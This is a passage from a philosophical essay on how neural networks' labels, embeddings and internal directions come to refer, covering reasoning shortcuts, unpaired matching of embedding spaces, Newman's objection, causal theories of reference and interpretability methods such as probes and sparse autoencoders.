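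Trying every swap of two labels can miss some shortcuts. Suppose that three outputs must have labels that go up by one each time, with 0 following 2. The labels can be 0, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1. Swapping any two labels breaks a rule, but shifting all three by the same amount does not. This is the cycle of three objects from the opening section, and here too fixing one label fixes the others.

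### Which shortcuts training produces

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, corrects the definition of symmetry that Takemura and colleagues use. They apply one relabelling to every output, which makes sense for digits but not for objects with colours, shapes and materials. Numbering the values of each attribute would force the definition to fit. But in one benchmark, this makes 91 per cent of the pairs of solutions look unrelated by any symmetry, and which shapes count as interchangeable depends on their order in a configuration file. If each attribute has its own relabelling, symmetries connect all the pairs.

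Xu then trained ten networks to add digits and ten to multiply them, using random pairs of all kinds. These networks learned the correct names and read both digits correctly about 97 per cent of the time. Xu found no misreadings that left the answer unchanged in 20,000 tests of addition, but found 94 in 20,000 tests of multiplication, all where the correct product was 0. When one digit is clearly a 0, the other makes no difference to the product, so training hardly corrects misreadings of the other digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the part of 0, all such misreadings involved 7 instead.

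Other answers also allowed mistakes. A network could read 1 + 1 as 0 + 2, for instance, which no consistent relabelling of the digits would do. Twelve answers allowed errors of this kind, but none occurred in 12,000 tests. Giving each position its own network made little difference. There were 101 shortcuts in multiplication, all with a product of 0, and one in addition, where a network read 2 and 7 as 7 and 2.

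Xu concludes that one should distinguish what symmetry permits, what the architecture can realize and what optimization selects. The distinction is useful, but optimization explains less of this result than it suggests. When the product is 0, one misreading is enough to produce a shortcut, whereas elsewhere two misreadings have to cancel out. Xu calculated that if the networks made the same errors independently at random, 99.9 per cent of the shortcuts would occur where the product is 0. Each network would have about 6.2 shortcuts instead of the observed 9.4, so training seems to account for the extra ones but not for where they occur. When two labellings are symmetrical, as in the odd-and-even task, optimization seems to arrive at one or the other more or less by chance.

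### The rules stay fixed

Putnam could have used any one-to-one relabelling α of the digits, without looking for symmetries, by reinterpreting "plus" as an operation that first undoes α and then adds. For the swap of 0 and 1, this operation takes c₁ and c₂ and gives 2 − c₁ − c₂, which makes every answer correct again. With "plus" reinterpreted in this way, all 3,628,800 one-to-one relabellings of the ten digits would fit any training data. With a shared network and ordinary addition, only two of them fit the 16 pairs, and only one fits the full set of pairs.

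So the one-to-one shortcuts are symmetries of the task, like the automorphisms of the cycle, and people can count and remove them. Teaching the network multiplication as well as addition works because "times" keeps its meaning. This would not answer Putnam's argument, because he would reinterpret "times" too. Shortcuts that merge concepts have no counterpart in his argument, since a permutation never sends two objects to the same one.

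The difference depends on who sets the rules. Marconato and colleagues expect shortcuts to affect systems that learn the rules together with the concepts, and these systems are closer to Putnam's case. If the learned rules can take any form, they can compensate for a relabelling as the reinterpreted "plus" does.

### What makes a digit correct

We can say that a network misreads a 4 as a 9 only if we know that the image shows a 4 and that the output "9" stands for nine. The definition of a reasoning shortcut assumes both, since it compares the network's concepts with the true ones that supposedly generated the images and the answers. In practice, the designers rely on people who can read handwritten digits and on a program in which "9" behaves like the number nine.

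Whether the network counts as wrong depends more on the designers' interpretation in some cases than in others. The network that exchanges 4 and 9 leads the program to answer 13 for 1 and 2, so one can find the fault from the answers without checking which label the network gave each digit. In the exclusive-or task with two images, one couldn't detect the swap from the answers. The network is wrong there only because people already call one shape 0 and the other 1. If nobody ever used it for anything else, one could just as well say that it follows a different convention.

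One can still ask, with Quine, what makes the designers' own word "nine" refer to nine and not to some proxy. The theory of reasoning shortcuts doesn't address this question. It is about whether the network's labels agree with the designers' words, so those words are the background language in Quine's sense, taken at face value.

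## Matching two embedding spaces without paired examples

The designers of a digit adder can compare its labels with their own. Matching two sets of vectors from different models is harder if we have no list of which vectors correspond. The models may have processed different texts, or one may have processed texts and the other photographs. We can still measure how similar the vectors within each set are to one another. Whether these similarities are enough to work out the correspondence depends on symmetry, as it did for the chain and the cycle of three objects.

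Each embedding here is a vector that represents a whole item, such as a passage or a picture. If two language models always make the same predictions, there is provably a linear map between the parts of their vectors that affect predictions, but researchers usually find this map by running both models on the same texts. Unpaired matching is the attempt to find a map without any shared items.

### Clusters, similarities and rotations

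Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, describes a simple method. It sorts the vectors in each space into about twenty clusters and computes the average vector of each cluster. It then measures the similarity between every two averages in the same space, using the cosine of the angle between them. This gives one table of similarities for each space, and the method looks for the pairing of clusters that makes the two tables agree best. If S and S′ are the tables, a pairing π has the score

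Σ S(i, j) · S′(π(i), π(j)),

and the pairing with the highest score wins.

Suppose that one space has clusters about food, medicine and sport. The similarity is 0.5 between food and medicine, 0.4 between medicine and sport, and 0.1 between food and sport. The other space has clusters P, Q and R, and nobody knows what they are about. The similarity is 0.6 between Q and R, 0.4 between P and R, and 0.2 between P and Q. Counting each pair of clusters once, the six possible pairings score as follows:

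| Food | Medicine | Sport | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | R | P | 0.48 |
| P | R | Q | 0.46 |
| R | Q | P | 0.42 |
| P | Q | R | 0.38 |
| R | P | Q | 0.34 |
| Q | P | R | 0.32 |

The two best pairings both match R to medicine but swap food and sport. Their scores are close because food and sport are about equally similar to medicine. If both similarities were 0.5, swapping food and sport would be an automorphism of the first table, so the two pairings would tie at 0.52 and no search could determine which was correct. A near-symmetry is almost as bad in practice, because a little noise in the measurements can give the wrong pairing the highest score.

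More clusters usually help because they provide more similarities to compare, and twenty clusters have 190. But there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair twenty clusters, so the method must use an approximate search. Dar conjectures, but doesn't prove, that the similarities contain enough information to identify the right pairing. A single attempt often goes wrong, so the method clusters and matches the data thirty times and combines the results.

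The method then describes each vector by its similarities to all the clusters. These descriptions are comparable across the two spaces, so the method can use them to provisionally pair each vector with the average of its nearest neighbours in the other space. It then finds the orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection that preserves all distances) that brings these pairs closest together. After applying the map, it pairs the vectors again and fits a new map, repeating this dozens of times.

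The method works only if the vectors are spread unevenly across directions, because otherwise every rotation would fit equally well.

### Two models of text

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced the first method for translating embeddings of whole texts between models without paired examples. The method, vec2vec, uses neural networks to map vectors from one space to the other and back. The networks are trained to produce vectors that another network can't distinguish from real ones, to preserve the similarities between vectors, and to recover the original vector when a translation is mapped back. In the main experiment, one model embedded a million short passages and the other embedded a million different ones.

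Jha and colleagues tested the result by translating the vector of each new text into the other space and ranking 8,192 candidates there by their closeness to the translation. A random ranking would place the true match at about 4,096 on average. Five models give twenty directions of translation. The true match's average rank was below 1.25 in fourteen of them and between 2.2 and 5.2 in the other six.

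Some of these successes are less impressive because three of the models start from the same network, BERT. Their coordinates are so similar that the vectors match almost perfectly without translation. Untranslated vectors from models with different starting points match no better than chance, so these pairs are a better test of vec2vec. Its average ranks on them were between 1.02 and 2.88.

The results were much more uneven when Jha and colleagues applied the same translators to 8,192 clinical records, which contain medical jargon that rarely appears in the training passages. The average rank was still 1.00 between two of the BERT models, but it was 23 for one of the pairs with different starting points and 1,414 for the worst pair. A rank of 1,414 is still much better than chance, so some of the structure carried over, but not enough to find a particular patient's record.

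Dar's simpler method did better than vec2vec on the original test. With about 26,000 passages for each model, the average rank was 1.10 or better in all twenty directions. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor. For one pair of models, the method often reached a worse solution, but this happened only occasionally after Dar raised the number of clusters from twenty to thirty. The result is also more informative than vec2vec's, whose flexible network might bend one space until it fits the other. Dar's map is linear and close to a rotation, so the two spaces must already have had nearly the same shape.

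### Images and captions

Text models learn from what people write, so the shared shape might reflect only habits of language. Matching texts with photographs is a stronger test. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* with seven image models and three language models, none of them trained on pairs of images and captions. Their method, GeoWarP, follows the same outline as Dar's but searches more thoroughly for the best pairing of clusters.

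The score for a match is the share of candidates that end up closer than the true one, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On a standard collection of captioned photographs, GeoWarP's average score was 0.154 and that of Dar's method was 0.223. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with their captions, scored 0.0006. Among a thousand captions, GeoWarP would on average place about 154 wrong ones ahead of the right one, and CLIP would place fewer than one.

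Vec2vec was close to chance on this task. It also averaged 0.41 when Schnaus and colleagues reran it on texts, although its ranks in the original experiments were nearly perfect. Much of the difference is probably because Jha and colleagues kept the best of several training runs, since the training is unstable, while Schnaus and colleagues averaged over runs.

GeoWarP's matches are accurate enough to preserve broad categories. Schnaus and colleagues took small photographs of ten kinds of things from the CIFAR-10 dataset, mapped each one into the text space, and chose the nearest of ten class descriptions. The choice was right 47.4 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. The matching also doesn't depend on a hidden pairing between photographs and captions. When the two came from different collections, the average score was 0.236, and most of the drop in score came from one way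 of computing the text vectors.

A few known pairs make a large difference. For one combination of models, Schnaus and colleagues supplied between 0 and 1,000 pairs and compared GeoWarP with seven other methods that learn from pairs:

- With no pairs at all, GeoWarP did as well as rival methods with 100 to 500 pairs. One rival never caught up with it.
- With up to 20 pairs, its score was between 14 and 28 times lower than the best rival's.
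- With 100 pairs it was still 3.2 times lower, but with 1,000 a plain orthogonal map fitted to the pairs did nearly as well.

These pairs are anchors in the sense used in the opening section. They are so effective here because the geometry already rules out most of the wrong correspondences, and a few examples can correct much of what remains.

Without paired examples, the method tends to find the right kind of scene but miss the details. It matches a caption about a kitchen to pictures of kitchens, but not to the particular kitchen described. Schnaus and colleagues found that image and text spaces resemble each other more in their large clusters than in the neighbourhoods of single items. A plausible interpretation is that the clusters are arranged asymmetrically enough that only one way of matching them fits well, while the items within each cluster can be matched in many ways that fit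 nearly as well.

Schnaus and colleagues also found that they could predict how well matching would work from how closely the two spaces' tables of similarities agree. Across pairs of models from seven scientific fields, this measure accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in the scores. But computing it requires knowing which items correspond. Nobody can yet tell reliably from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to match, so someone with no pairs would get a matching without knowing how far to trust it. This is a limit on knowledge, not an indeterminacy of Quine's kind, because there is a fact about which caption describes which photograph.

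### Reading a network's labels from its weights

A smaller experiment tests the method on units inside a network. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, with one output unit for each digit. Each output unit has fifty incoming connections, whose strengths form a vector. Lässig shuffled the ten units of a trained network, computed the similarities between their vectors, and tried to work out from the similarities alone which unit stood for which digit.

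The procedure compares the similarities with a reference table averaged over five other networks, and tries all 3,628,800 orderings of the units to find the best fit. It correctly identified 38 per cent of the units in networks trained in the standard way, compared with 10 per cent by chance, and all of the units in networks trained with dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training. The two kinds of network classified digits about equally well, so one couldn't have predicted the difference from their performance.

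Near-symmetries account for the difference. In the standard networks, the correct ordering fitted the reference table only slightly better than many wrong ones, whereas in the dropout networks it fitted far better. Lässig also tried the procedure on smaller groups of units from the dropout networks. With two units it did no better than chance, because two vectors have only one similarity between them and swapping them leaves it unchanged. Adding more units raised the results further above chance.

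Lässig concludes that the relations among the units completely determine what each one represents, and anticipates the objection that the decoding procedure is itself an outside interpreter. Lässig replies that the procedure finds structure already in the networks, and that it also works across networks of different designs. This is a good reply as far as the structure goes, but the reference table comes from networks whose units Lässig had already labelled. Swapping the labels "4" and "9" in that table would have swapped them in every decoded network, and the fit would have been exactly the same. The experiment shows that a unit in one network has the same role as a unit in another, but the information that this role belongs to the digit 4 came from people who knew what the reference networks' units responded to.

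### Søgaard's argument

Results like these bear on whether a system that has only processed text could learn what words refer to. In a 2020 thought experiment, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and listens to two islanders exchanging messages. It learns the statistical patterns so well that it can take over one side of the conversation. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would still not know what a coconut is, because it has nothing to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts.

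Søgaard replied that the patterns in which words occur connect them to things. People who describe a hiking trip use words such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping", and these words occur together because the things do. A language model that learns these patterns will therefore arrange words much as people's experience arranges the things. If the arrangement of words matches the arrangement of, say, images, a system could match words to images without being given paired examples.

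Søgaard illustrates this with a radio that has a one-pixel camera and a program for finding patterns in speech. The program detects that "violet" and "purple" occur in more similar contexts than "yellow" and "turquoise" do. Eventually, its arrangement of colour words has the same shape as the camera's arrangement of colours. The radio can then map the words onto the colours, unless the colour words all lie at equal distances on a sphere.

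That exception is too narrow, because other symmetries would cause the same problem. If exchanging red with green and yellow with blue left all the similarities among colours unchanged, the radio would have two equally good mappings and no way to choose between them, even though the colours were not all equally far apart. How often this happens is an empirical question. Søgaard's own experiment on words and images used some known pairs, but GeoWarP has since shown that a rough match is possible without any. Søgaard was therefore right, and the sceptics wrong, on the narrower point that text contains information about which pictures go with which words, and that one can extract some of it without paired examples.

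It doesn't follow that a word refers because of its position in the shared arrangement. Ramidi and Scharp, who are sympathetic to Søgaard, point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) that "dragon" has almost the same place among English words as its counterpart has among Portuguese words, close to the words for serpents and monsters, and that pictures of dragons have a similar place among pictures. The match is as good as it is for many other words, but there are no dragons for the word to refer to.

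### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general difficulty almost a century earlier. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the external world. Newman responded in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He defined two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners are. For example, we can map a group of people by drawing a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, although lines are nothing like acquaintance.

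Newman then pointed out that knowing *some* relation gives a collection of things a certain structure tells us almost nothing about the collection. For example, a spoon, the Moon and Napoleon form a chain under the relation that holds between the spoon and the Moon, between the Moon and Napoleon, and in no other case. We could give any three things any three-member structure in the same way. If all we know about the world is that some relation gives it structure W, we know only how many things it contains.

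Newman thought it wouldn't help to require that the relation be real and not just a list of pairs, as Demopoulos and Friedman explain in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. Suppose we want a relation that connects one object with each of three others but doesn't connect those three with each other. We can name the first object with a Roman letter and the others with Greek letters, and use the relation of having names from different alphabets. This relation is real, and we can produce one like it for any structure. Russell couldn't require the relation to be important either, because choosing the important one would require knowing more about it than which things it connects, and he had denied that we know more.

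Newman's objection would defeat Søgaard's claim if it were only that the things in the world stand in some relation that mirrors the arrangement of a model's words. In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), Li, Karamolegkou, Søgaard and colleagues reply that the claim is about a specific relation, that of being nearest neighbours, which they chose before they looked for a match. Newman had allowed that statements about structure are informative if they concern "a given, definite, relation". The group compared nearest neighbours in language models with those in brain scans of people taking in stories. After fitting a linear map to known pairs, they could find the word someone was reading among the ten nearest candidates in up to about a quarter of cases, compared with less than 1 per cent by chance.

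This reply is sound for two sets of vectors. Anyone can compute the similarities without knowing the correspondence, and the match could have failed, as it does for models whose geometries differ. In terms of the three-object example, the researchers keep the arrows fixed, so more than one correspondence fits only where the arrows have a symmetry.

The reply is less complete when one side is things in the world rather than vectors. Coconuts and mountains have no cosine similarity, and comparing words with a vision model's vectors for them would again match vectors with vectors. One could instead name a relation among the things themselves, such as occurring together in human experience. Søgaard, unlike Russell, is free to do this, and the comparison is then far from trivial. But the connection between words and the world then depends on the choice of this relation as well as on structure,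 and one can ask what makes it the right choice.

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two ways of reading Newman. If we know only that some relations satisfy our theory, we know at most how many things there are. If our knowledge singles out one structure, we know a great deal about how things are related, but not which things they are. Research on embeddings gives us this second kind of knowledge, so it still leaves open which things are related, which was Putnam's subject.

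Li and colleagues add that structural similarity can ground content if the system uses the relations. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, by the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025; not the Williams who wrote about permutation arguments), develops this condition. Correspondences are easy to find, so one counts as representation only if the system uses it and this explains why the system succeeds at some task. For example, rats have brain cells that are active in particular places, and the cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. If a rat uses these connections to plan a short route, it succeeds because the connections mirror the layout of the place.

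The condition is harder for a language model to meet, because its tasks consist of producing text. Researchers have found that models' vectors for colour words roughly mirror how people perceive colours. This similarity might help explain the models' success, but it might also be a by-product, if the models exploit a pattern in how people use colour words and that pattern happens to mirror the colours. Williams takes seriously the possibility that models trained only on text represent the world, but thinks it has to be supported by evidence about their inner workings. Aligning a language model with an image model doesn't settle the matter, because the language model doesn't use the researcher's map.

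### Relabelling both systems at once

Suppose matching worked perfectly, so that the vector for the word "cat" was always mapped to an image model's vector for pictures of cats. We could still apply Putnam's exchange of cats for cherries and reinterpret both vectors as standing for cherries. If we reinterpreted "similar" accordingly, every similarity in both spaces would still correspond to a relation in the world. The vectors themselves would not change, so the match would be as good as before.

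This is compensated relabelling applied to two systems together, and unpaired matching can't detect it because the procedure uses only vectors. Adding more systems makes no difference, because even if models of sound, brain scans and a hundred languages all matched one another, the same exchange would apply to all of them.

Matching does rule out relabelling one system while leaving the other alone. If the image vector stands for cats and the match preserves what vectors stand for, the word vector can't stand for cherries. This constraint is why Jha and colleagues could use vec2vec to extract information from unidentified vectors, including diseases from patients' records and names from company emails. They translated the vectors into the space of a model they could run on texts of their own choosing, so they already knew which texts that model's vectors belonged to.

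Ramidi and Scharp make the same kind of conditional claim about the octopus. If it knew what the vectors in one space refer to and how that space maps to another, it could find out what the vectors in the other refer to. They give the octopus a camera, as Søgaard did with the radio. The camera produces more vectors to match, but it also provides a causal link to coconuts that matching cannot, because light from a coconut reaches the camera and changes what it records.

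Their explanation of why the spaces share a shape relies on the same kind of connection. Things occur together in the world, people experience them together, and the texts and pictures people make preserve the pattern. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that a model's words have meaning if they show the right patterns and those patterns have the right causes. Swapping cats for cherries preserves the patterns, so only the requirement about causes could rule it out.

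## Causal accounts of reference, for words and for directions

According to the causal theory of reference, the word "cat" refers to cats rather than cherries roughly because cats cause people to say it. More precisely, cats have the right kind of historical connection to the way people use the word.

The theory comes mainly from lectures that the American philosopher Saul Kripke gave in 1970, and from Putnam's work of the same period. In Kripke's account, someone names a thing, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Later speakers refer to the original thing even if most of what they believe about it is false. Hartry Field argued in 1972 that anyone who thinks the world is entirely physical needs some account of this kind. A list that pairs each name with its bearer doesn't explain reference, just as a list of the elements' valences doesn't explain why they combine as they do.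 Michael Devitt added that people ground a name in its bearer each time they use it in the bearer's presence, so the connection doesn't depend on a single naming ceremony.

Lewis's distinction between meeting a constraint and making its description true answers Putnam's just-more-theory reply to the causal account. Lampronti (2024), in *Why the Causal Theory of Reference Fails to Immunize Metaphysical Realism*, takes Putnam's side. He argues that the causal theory is either an empirical theory, whose words one can reinterpret along with all the others, or a belief in magic. But the realist needs only an empirical theory, since reinterpreting its words doesn't change what causes what. Putnam did not object to such theories as science. At the start of *Realism and Reason*, he describes one kind of realism as an empirical theory, according to which language helps people reach their goals because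 they build a symbolic representation of their environment.

### Which link in the chain

A more serious difficulty is that every use of a word has many causes. When a cat makes someone say "cat", light leaves its fur, forms an image on the retina and sets off activity in the brain. The cat's parents are causes too. The theory has to explain why the word refers to the cat and not to the retinal image or the parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the problem as separating the causes that determine content from those that don't. For example, a blow to the head might make someone think of a dog, but the thought isn't about blows to the head.

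One answer is that the referent is what the chains have in common. People see cats from many angles, and also hear and touch them. A cat is present in all these cases, but no single retinal image is. Jerry Fodor proposed another test in 1987. On a dark night, a cow may cause someone to think "horse". Cows cause this thought only because horses do, but horses would still cause it if cows didn't. Fodor concluded that the thought is about horses.

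These answers deal with retinal images and misidentified cows, but not with things that are present whenever a cat is. Every causal chain that includes a cat also includes the cat's surface and an animal. Someone who points at Ajax to introduce a new word for cats must therefore name him as a cat rather than as an animal. If the speaker does this by thinking of him as a cat, the theory relies on a thought that already refers. A causal constraint therefore excludes cherries and numbers but leaves a few candidates that are always present with a cat, much like those that Nimtz's restrictions on behaviour left for "tiger".

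### Names that a model picks up from text

Mandelkern and Linzen use an example to show how little a speaker needs to know about someone to refer to him. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, according to which Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved it. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, because a chain of earlier uses connects the name to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would say nothing about anybody, because no such chain leads to their marks.

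Putnam's best-known example extends the point to words for kinds of stuff. Twin Earth is a planet like ours, except that its rivers contain XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam also observed that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to experts.

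A language model's training text consists largely of words with such histories. If a model trained on Luke's sentence outputs it, Mandelkern and Linzen think that its "Peano" may refer to Peano for the same reason Luke's does. Neither the model nor Luke has met Peano or knows anything true about him. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text, and learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy's words refer to things he has never encountered. But Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, and whether it needs an intention to use words as the community does.

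Kripke required each new speaker to "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person who passed the name on. That intention is central to Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), which argues that history can't determine reference without it. Explaining why "water" refers to H₂O and not to something else requires a relevant difference between the two. History excludes XYZ, which played no part in the use of the English word. But oxygen was present whenever water was, so the word's history leads back to oxygen as well.

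Deferring to chemists, who might use "water" only for pure samples of H₂O, does not help either. Chemists also use the word for drinking water, and even in the laboratory what they count as water varies with the experiment. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to only the right uses, and Ostertag doubts that a history alone can explain how they do it.

This is a version of the problem about links, and Ostertag is right that history alone doesn't solve it. But the problem is how the community's word first came to refer to water, and Luke doesn't have to solve that. Other people have fixed a word's reference, by whatever means that takes, before he learns it. If a model can pick up words as he does, its words get their reference the same way. The remaining dispute is whether picking up a word requires an intention and whether a model can have one. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle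 prevents models' words from referring if models have such intentions, or if reference doesn't depend on deferring to other people's usage. He doubts that either condition holds.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), object from the standpoint of internalism, which explains meaning by structures in the speaker's mind. They allow that causal chains suit names like "Peano", but ask what the chains for "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. They also ask what "here" could refer to in the output of a model that has no particular location. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, they hold that it is people who refer, not words. But they still want to call a model's claims true or false, since otherwise nobody could fault a model's biography of Peano for wrongly placing him in Bologna. They propose that a model's text can be *about* Peano, as it would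 be if a person had written it, even though the model doesn't refer to him.

The restriction to names and words for kinds is fair, and nearly all of Mandelkern and Linzen's examples are one or the other. The benefit of retreating from reference to aboutness is less clear. If a text is about electrons and not about their proxies, something must make it so. Baggio and Murphy point to the human term "electron", which raises the question of what connects that term with electrons.

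### Vectors with a history

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) tries to answer a separate question about the vectors inside a model. It sets aside several relations that researchers call grounding, such as links between a word and stored images or between one word and others, because these only connect representations with other representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that only a connection with things in the world is relevant here, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

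Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state in a network represents something only if it carries information about it and has persisted because that information helped the system succeed. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and a state in a network might carry information in the same way. But smoke doesn't represent anything, and a state that stands for whatever causes it can never be wrong. A history of selection makes error possible by giving the state a function. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them for that reason. If such a cell fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene, because its function is to detect edges.

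A language model is causally connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text. For selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière point mainly to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If this training rewards accurate answers, some internal states persist because they carry information about the world. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction may sometimes be enough. A model trained to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the pieces, because this helps it predict the next move. They don't think a model needs a camera, and a camera wouldn't be enough by itself, because training might select a state only for tracking patterns of pixels.

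Søgaard objects to their reliance on fine-tuning. If a model is already so good that fine-tuning changes none of its weights, the original and the fine-tuned copy are identical, yet on their account only the copy's states refer to anything. An externalist can accept that identical systems differ in reference, as the speakers on Earth and Twin Earth do. But the account should specify whether testing a state and leaving it unchanged counts as selection. It plausibly does, since natural selection also preserves traits that already work.

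Rhee (2026) makes a more general criticism in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. He accepts the causal chains but rejects what he calls referential atomism, which treats reference as a link between one expression and one thing. A model represents "Paris" differently in texts about capital cities, the Louvre, and Paris, Texas. Rhee thinks that reference depends on the distinctions, corrections and inferences that together let speakers keep to a topic.

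This is a convincing description of how people and models handle words, but it offers little help against Putnam, because a permutation preserves all the distinctions, corrections and inferences. A permutation does break the link between a word and the particular things that caused people to use it. An account that gave up atomism altogether couldn't use that link against Putnam, but Rhee's can, because it traces the profiles back to people's dealings with the world.

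### What a direction responds to, causes and was trained to track

Most of what connects "Peano" with Peano is a naming ceremony, the speakers who passed the name on, and their deference to experts. A direction in a network has none of these, because nobody uses it as a name. We can still ask what varies with the direction in the inputs, what happens to the outputs when someone changes it, and what training shaped it to track. Speakers who correct one another tend to keep the answers to such questions consistent for a word, but the answers for a direction can differ.

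Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies an image's features by fixed weights, adds the results, and outputs "Wolf" if the total is high enough. Its "wolf" state is therefore a single direction in the space of features. On 60 further photographs, it output "Wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

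| Photograph | In training? | Answer | If the state stands for wolves | If the state stands for snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Yes | Wolf | Correct | Correct |
| Husky without snow | Yes | Husky | Correct | Correct |
| Wolf without snow | No | Husky | Wrong | Correct |
| Husky in snow | No | Wolf | Wrong | Correct |

Ribeiro and colleagues showed people ten of the classifier's answers, including one mistake of each kind. More than a third of the people trusted the classifier, and a little less than half mentioned snow as something it might be using.

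The state varies with snow in the inputs, but it causes the classifier to answer "Wolf", a word that English speakers use for wolves. If someone artificially raised the state while the classifier was processing a picture of a green field, the classifier would also answer "Wolf".

It is less clear what training shaped the state to track. The labels were for wolves, so one could say that its function is to detect wolves and that it makes a mistake when it responds to a husky in snow. But Coelho Mollo and Millière's account also requires the state to have persisted because of the information it carried, and in the training photographs snow and wolves carried the same information about the labels. The mechanism supports snow as the answer, because painting out only the snow should lower the state's activation, while painting out only the wolf should not. Fodor's test gives the same result, because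 wolves activate the state only by appearing in snow. Frogs snap at any small, dark, moving thing, and philosophers have long had a similar dispute about whether the state that triggers the snap stands for flies or for all such things.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis 2024) treats the classifier as a case of Quine's inscrutability, in which "wolf" designates snow. This fits the training photographs, where snow and wolves always occur together. But a photograph of a wolf on grass separates the two, whereas Quine chose rabbits and rabbit parts because no observation could separate them. A more Quinean question is whether the state stands for snow, for its white surface, or for bright pixels along the bottom of the image. A light background works as well as snow, which is a reason to prefer the pixels.

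In language models, too, the inputs that activate a direction can differ from its effects on the output. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks a representation down into a few active directions, called features, from a very large set. Researchers often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) describes a feature that responds strongly to the word "primary". With enough amplification, it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school", but it did not make the model write about anything primary. A label based on only one of these words would leave out either what activates the feature or how it affects the output.

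Effects also have to be measured with care. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the same intervention can have different effects on different inputs, and sometimes the opposite of the intended one. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a simpler problem in a toy model whose true features were known. One direction matched its feature with the sign reversed, so increasing it decreased the feature. Because the model's output stage cut off negative values, the measured effect was exactly zero, and the direction wrongly appeared to do nothing.

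None of the three readings obviously gives the referent of a direction. If a direction refers to whatever it covaries with, it can never misrepresent anything. Effects on outputs connect a direction to the world only once someone interprets the outputs, and a training history can support two answers at once. The readings are much more persuasive when they agree. It would be hard to deny that a direction stands for wolves, or something very close to them, if it responded to wolves with or without snow, made the model write about wolves when amplified, and had persisted in training because tracking wolves was useful.

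### The cost of anchors

Researchers often train a linear probe to find a direction for a concept they have already chosen. The probe is a weighted sum of a representation's coordinates, fitted to examples that people have labelled. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as linear probes "without known labels", so someone has to name the directions afterwards. In both cases, the labels are anchors that tie a direction to a concept. If there is no noise, simple algebra gives the number of labels needed.

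Suppose that the vectors of two models differ by an unknown invertible matrix A. In the cat-and-dog example, the vector (2, 1) in one model corresponded to (3, 1) in the other. The true matrix, [[1, 1], [0, 1]], sends (2, 1) to (3, 1), but so does [[2, −1], [0, 1]]. If we also know that (0, 1) corresponds to (1, 1), then only the true matrix fits both pairs, since the other sends (0, 1) to (−1, 1).

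In d dimensions, A has d² entries and each pair of vectors gives d equations, so d pairs are enough to determine A if the vectors from the first model are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If F has these vectors as its columns and F′ has their partners, then F′ = AF, so A = F′F⁻¹. With fewer pairs, some non-zero vector n is at right angles to all the known vectors from the first model, so adding the matrix unᵀ to A, for any vector u, doesn't affect the known pairs. If both models have 1,000 coordinates, 1,000 independent pairs are therefore needed to fix the million entries of A.

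Naming concepts takes fewer labels if training has already separated them. With k concepts, k − 1 labels fix the permutation, because the last concept gets the one remaining name. For ten concepts, the number of possible assignments falls from 3,628,800 to 120 after five labels, to two after eight and to one after nine. If the signs are also undetermined, the tenth concept needs a label as well, to show which end of its direction is positive. Known relations among the concepts can further reduce the number of labels needed, as in the cycle of three objects, where one anchor was enough.

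A single probe has d weights, so d independent labelled examples determine it. But with d or fewer independent examples, some probe will fit the labels whatever they are, even if they are random. A good fit is then no evidence that the representation contains the concept, so researchers have to test the probe on new examples. Noisy labels increase the number of examples needed.

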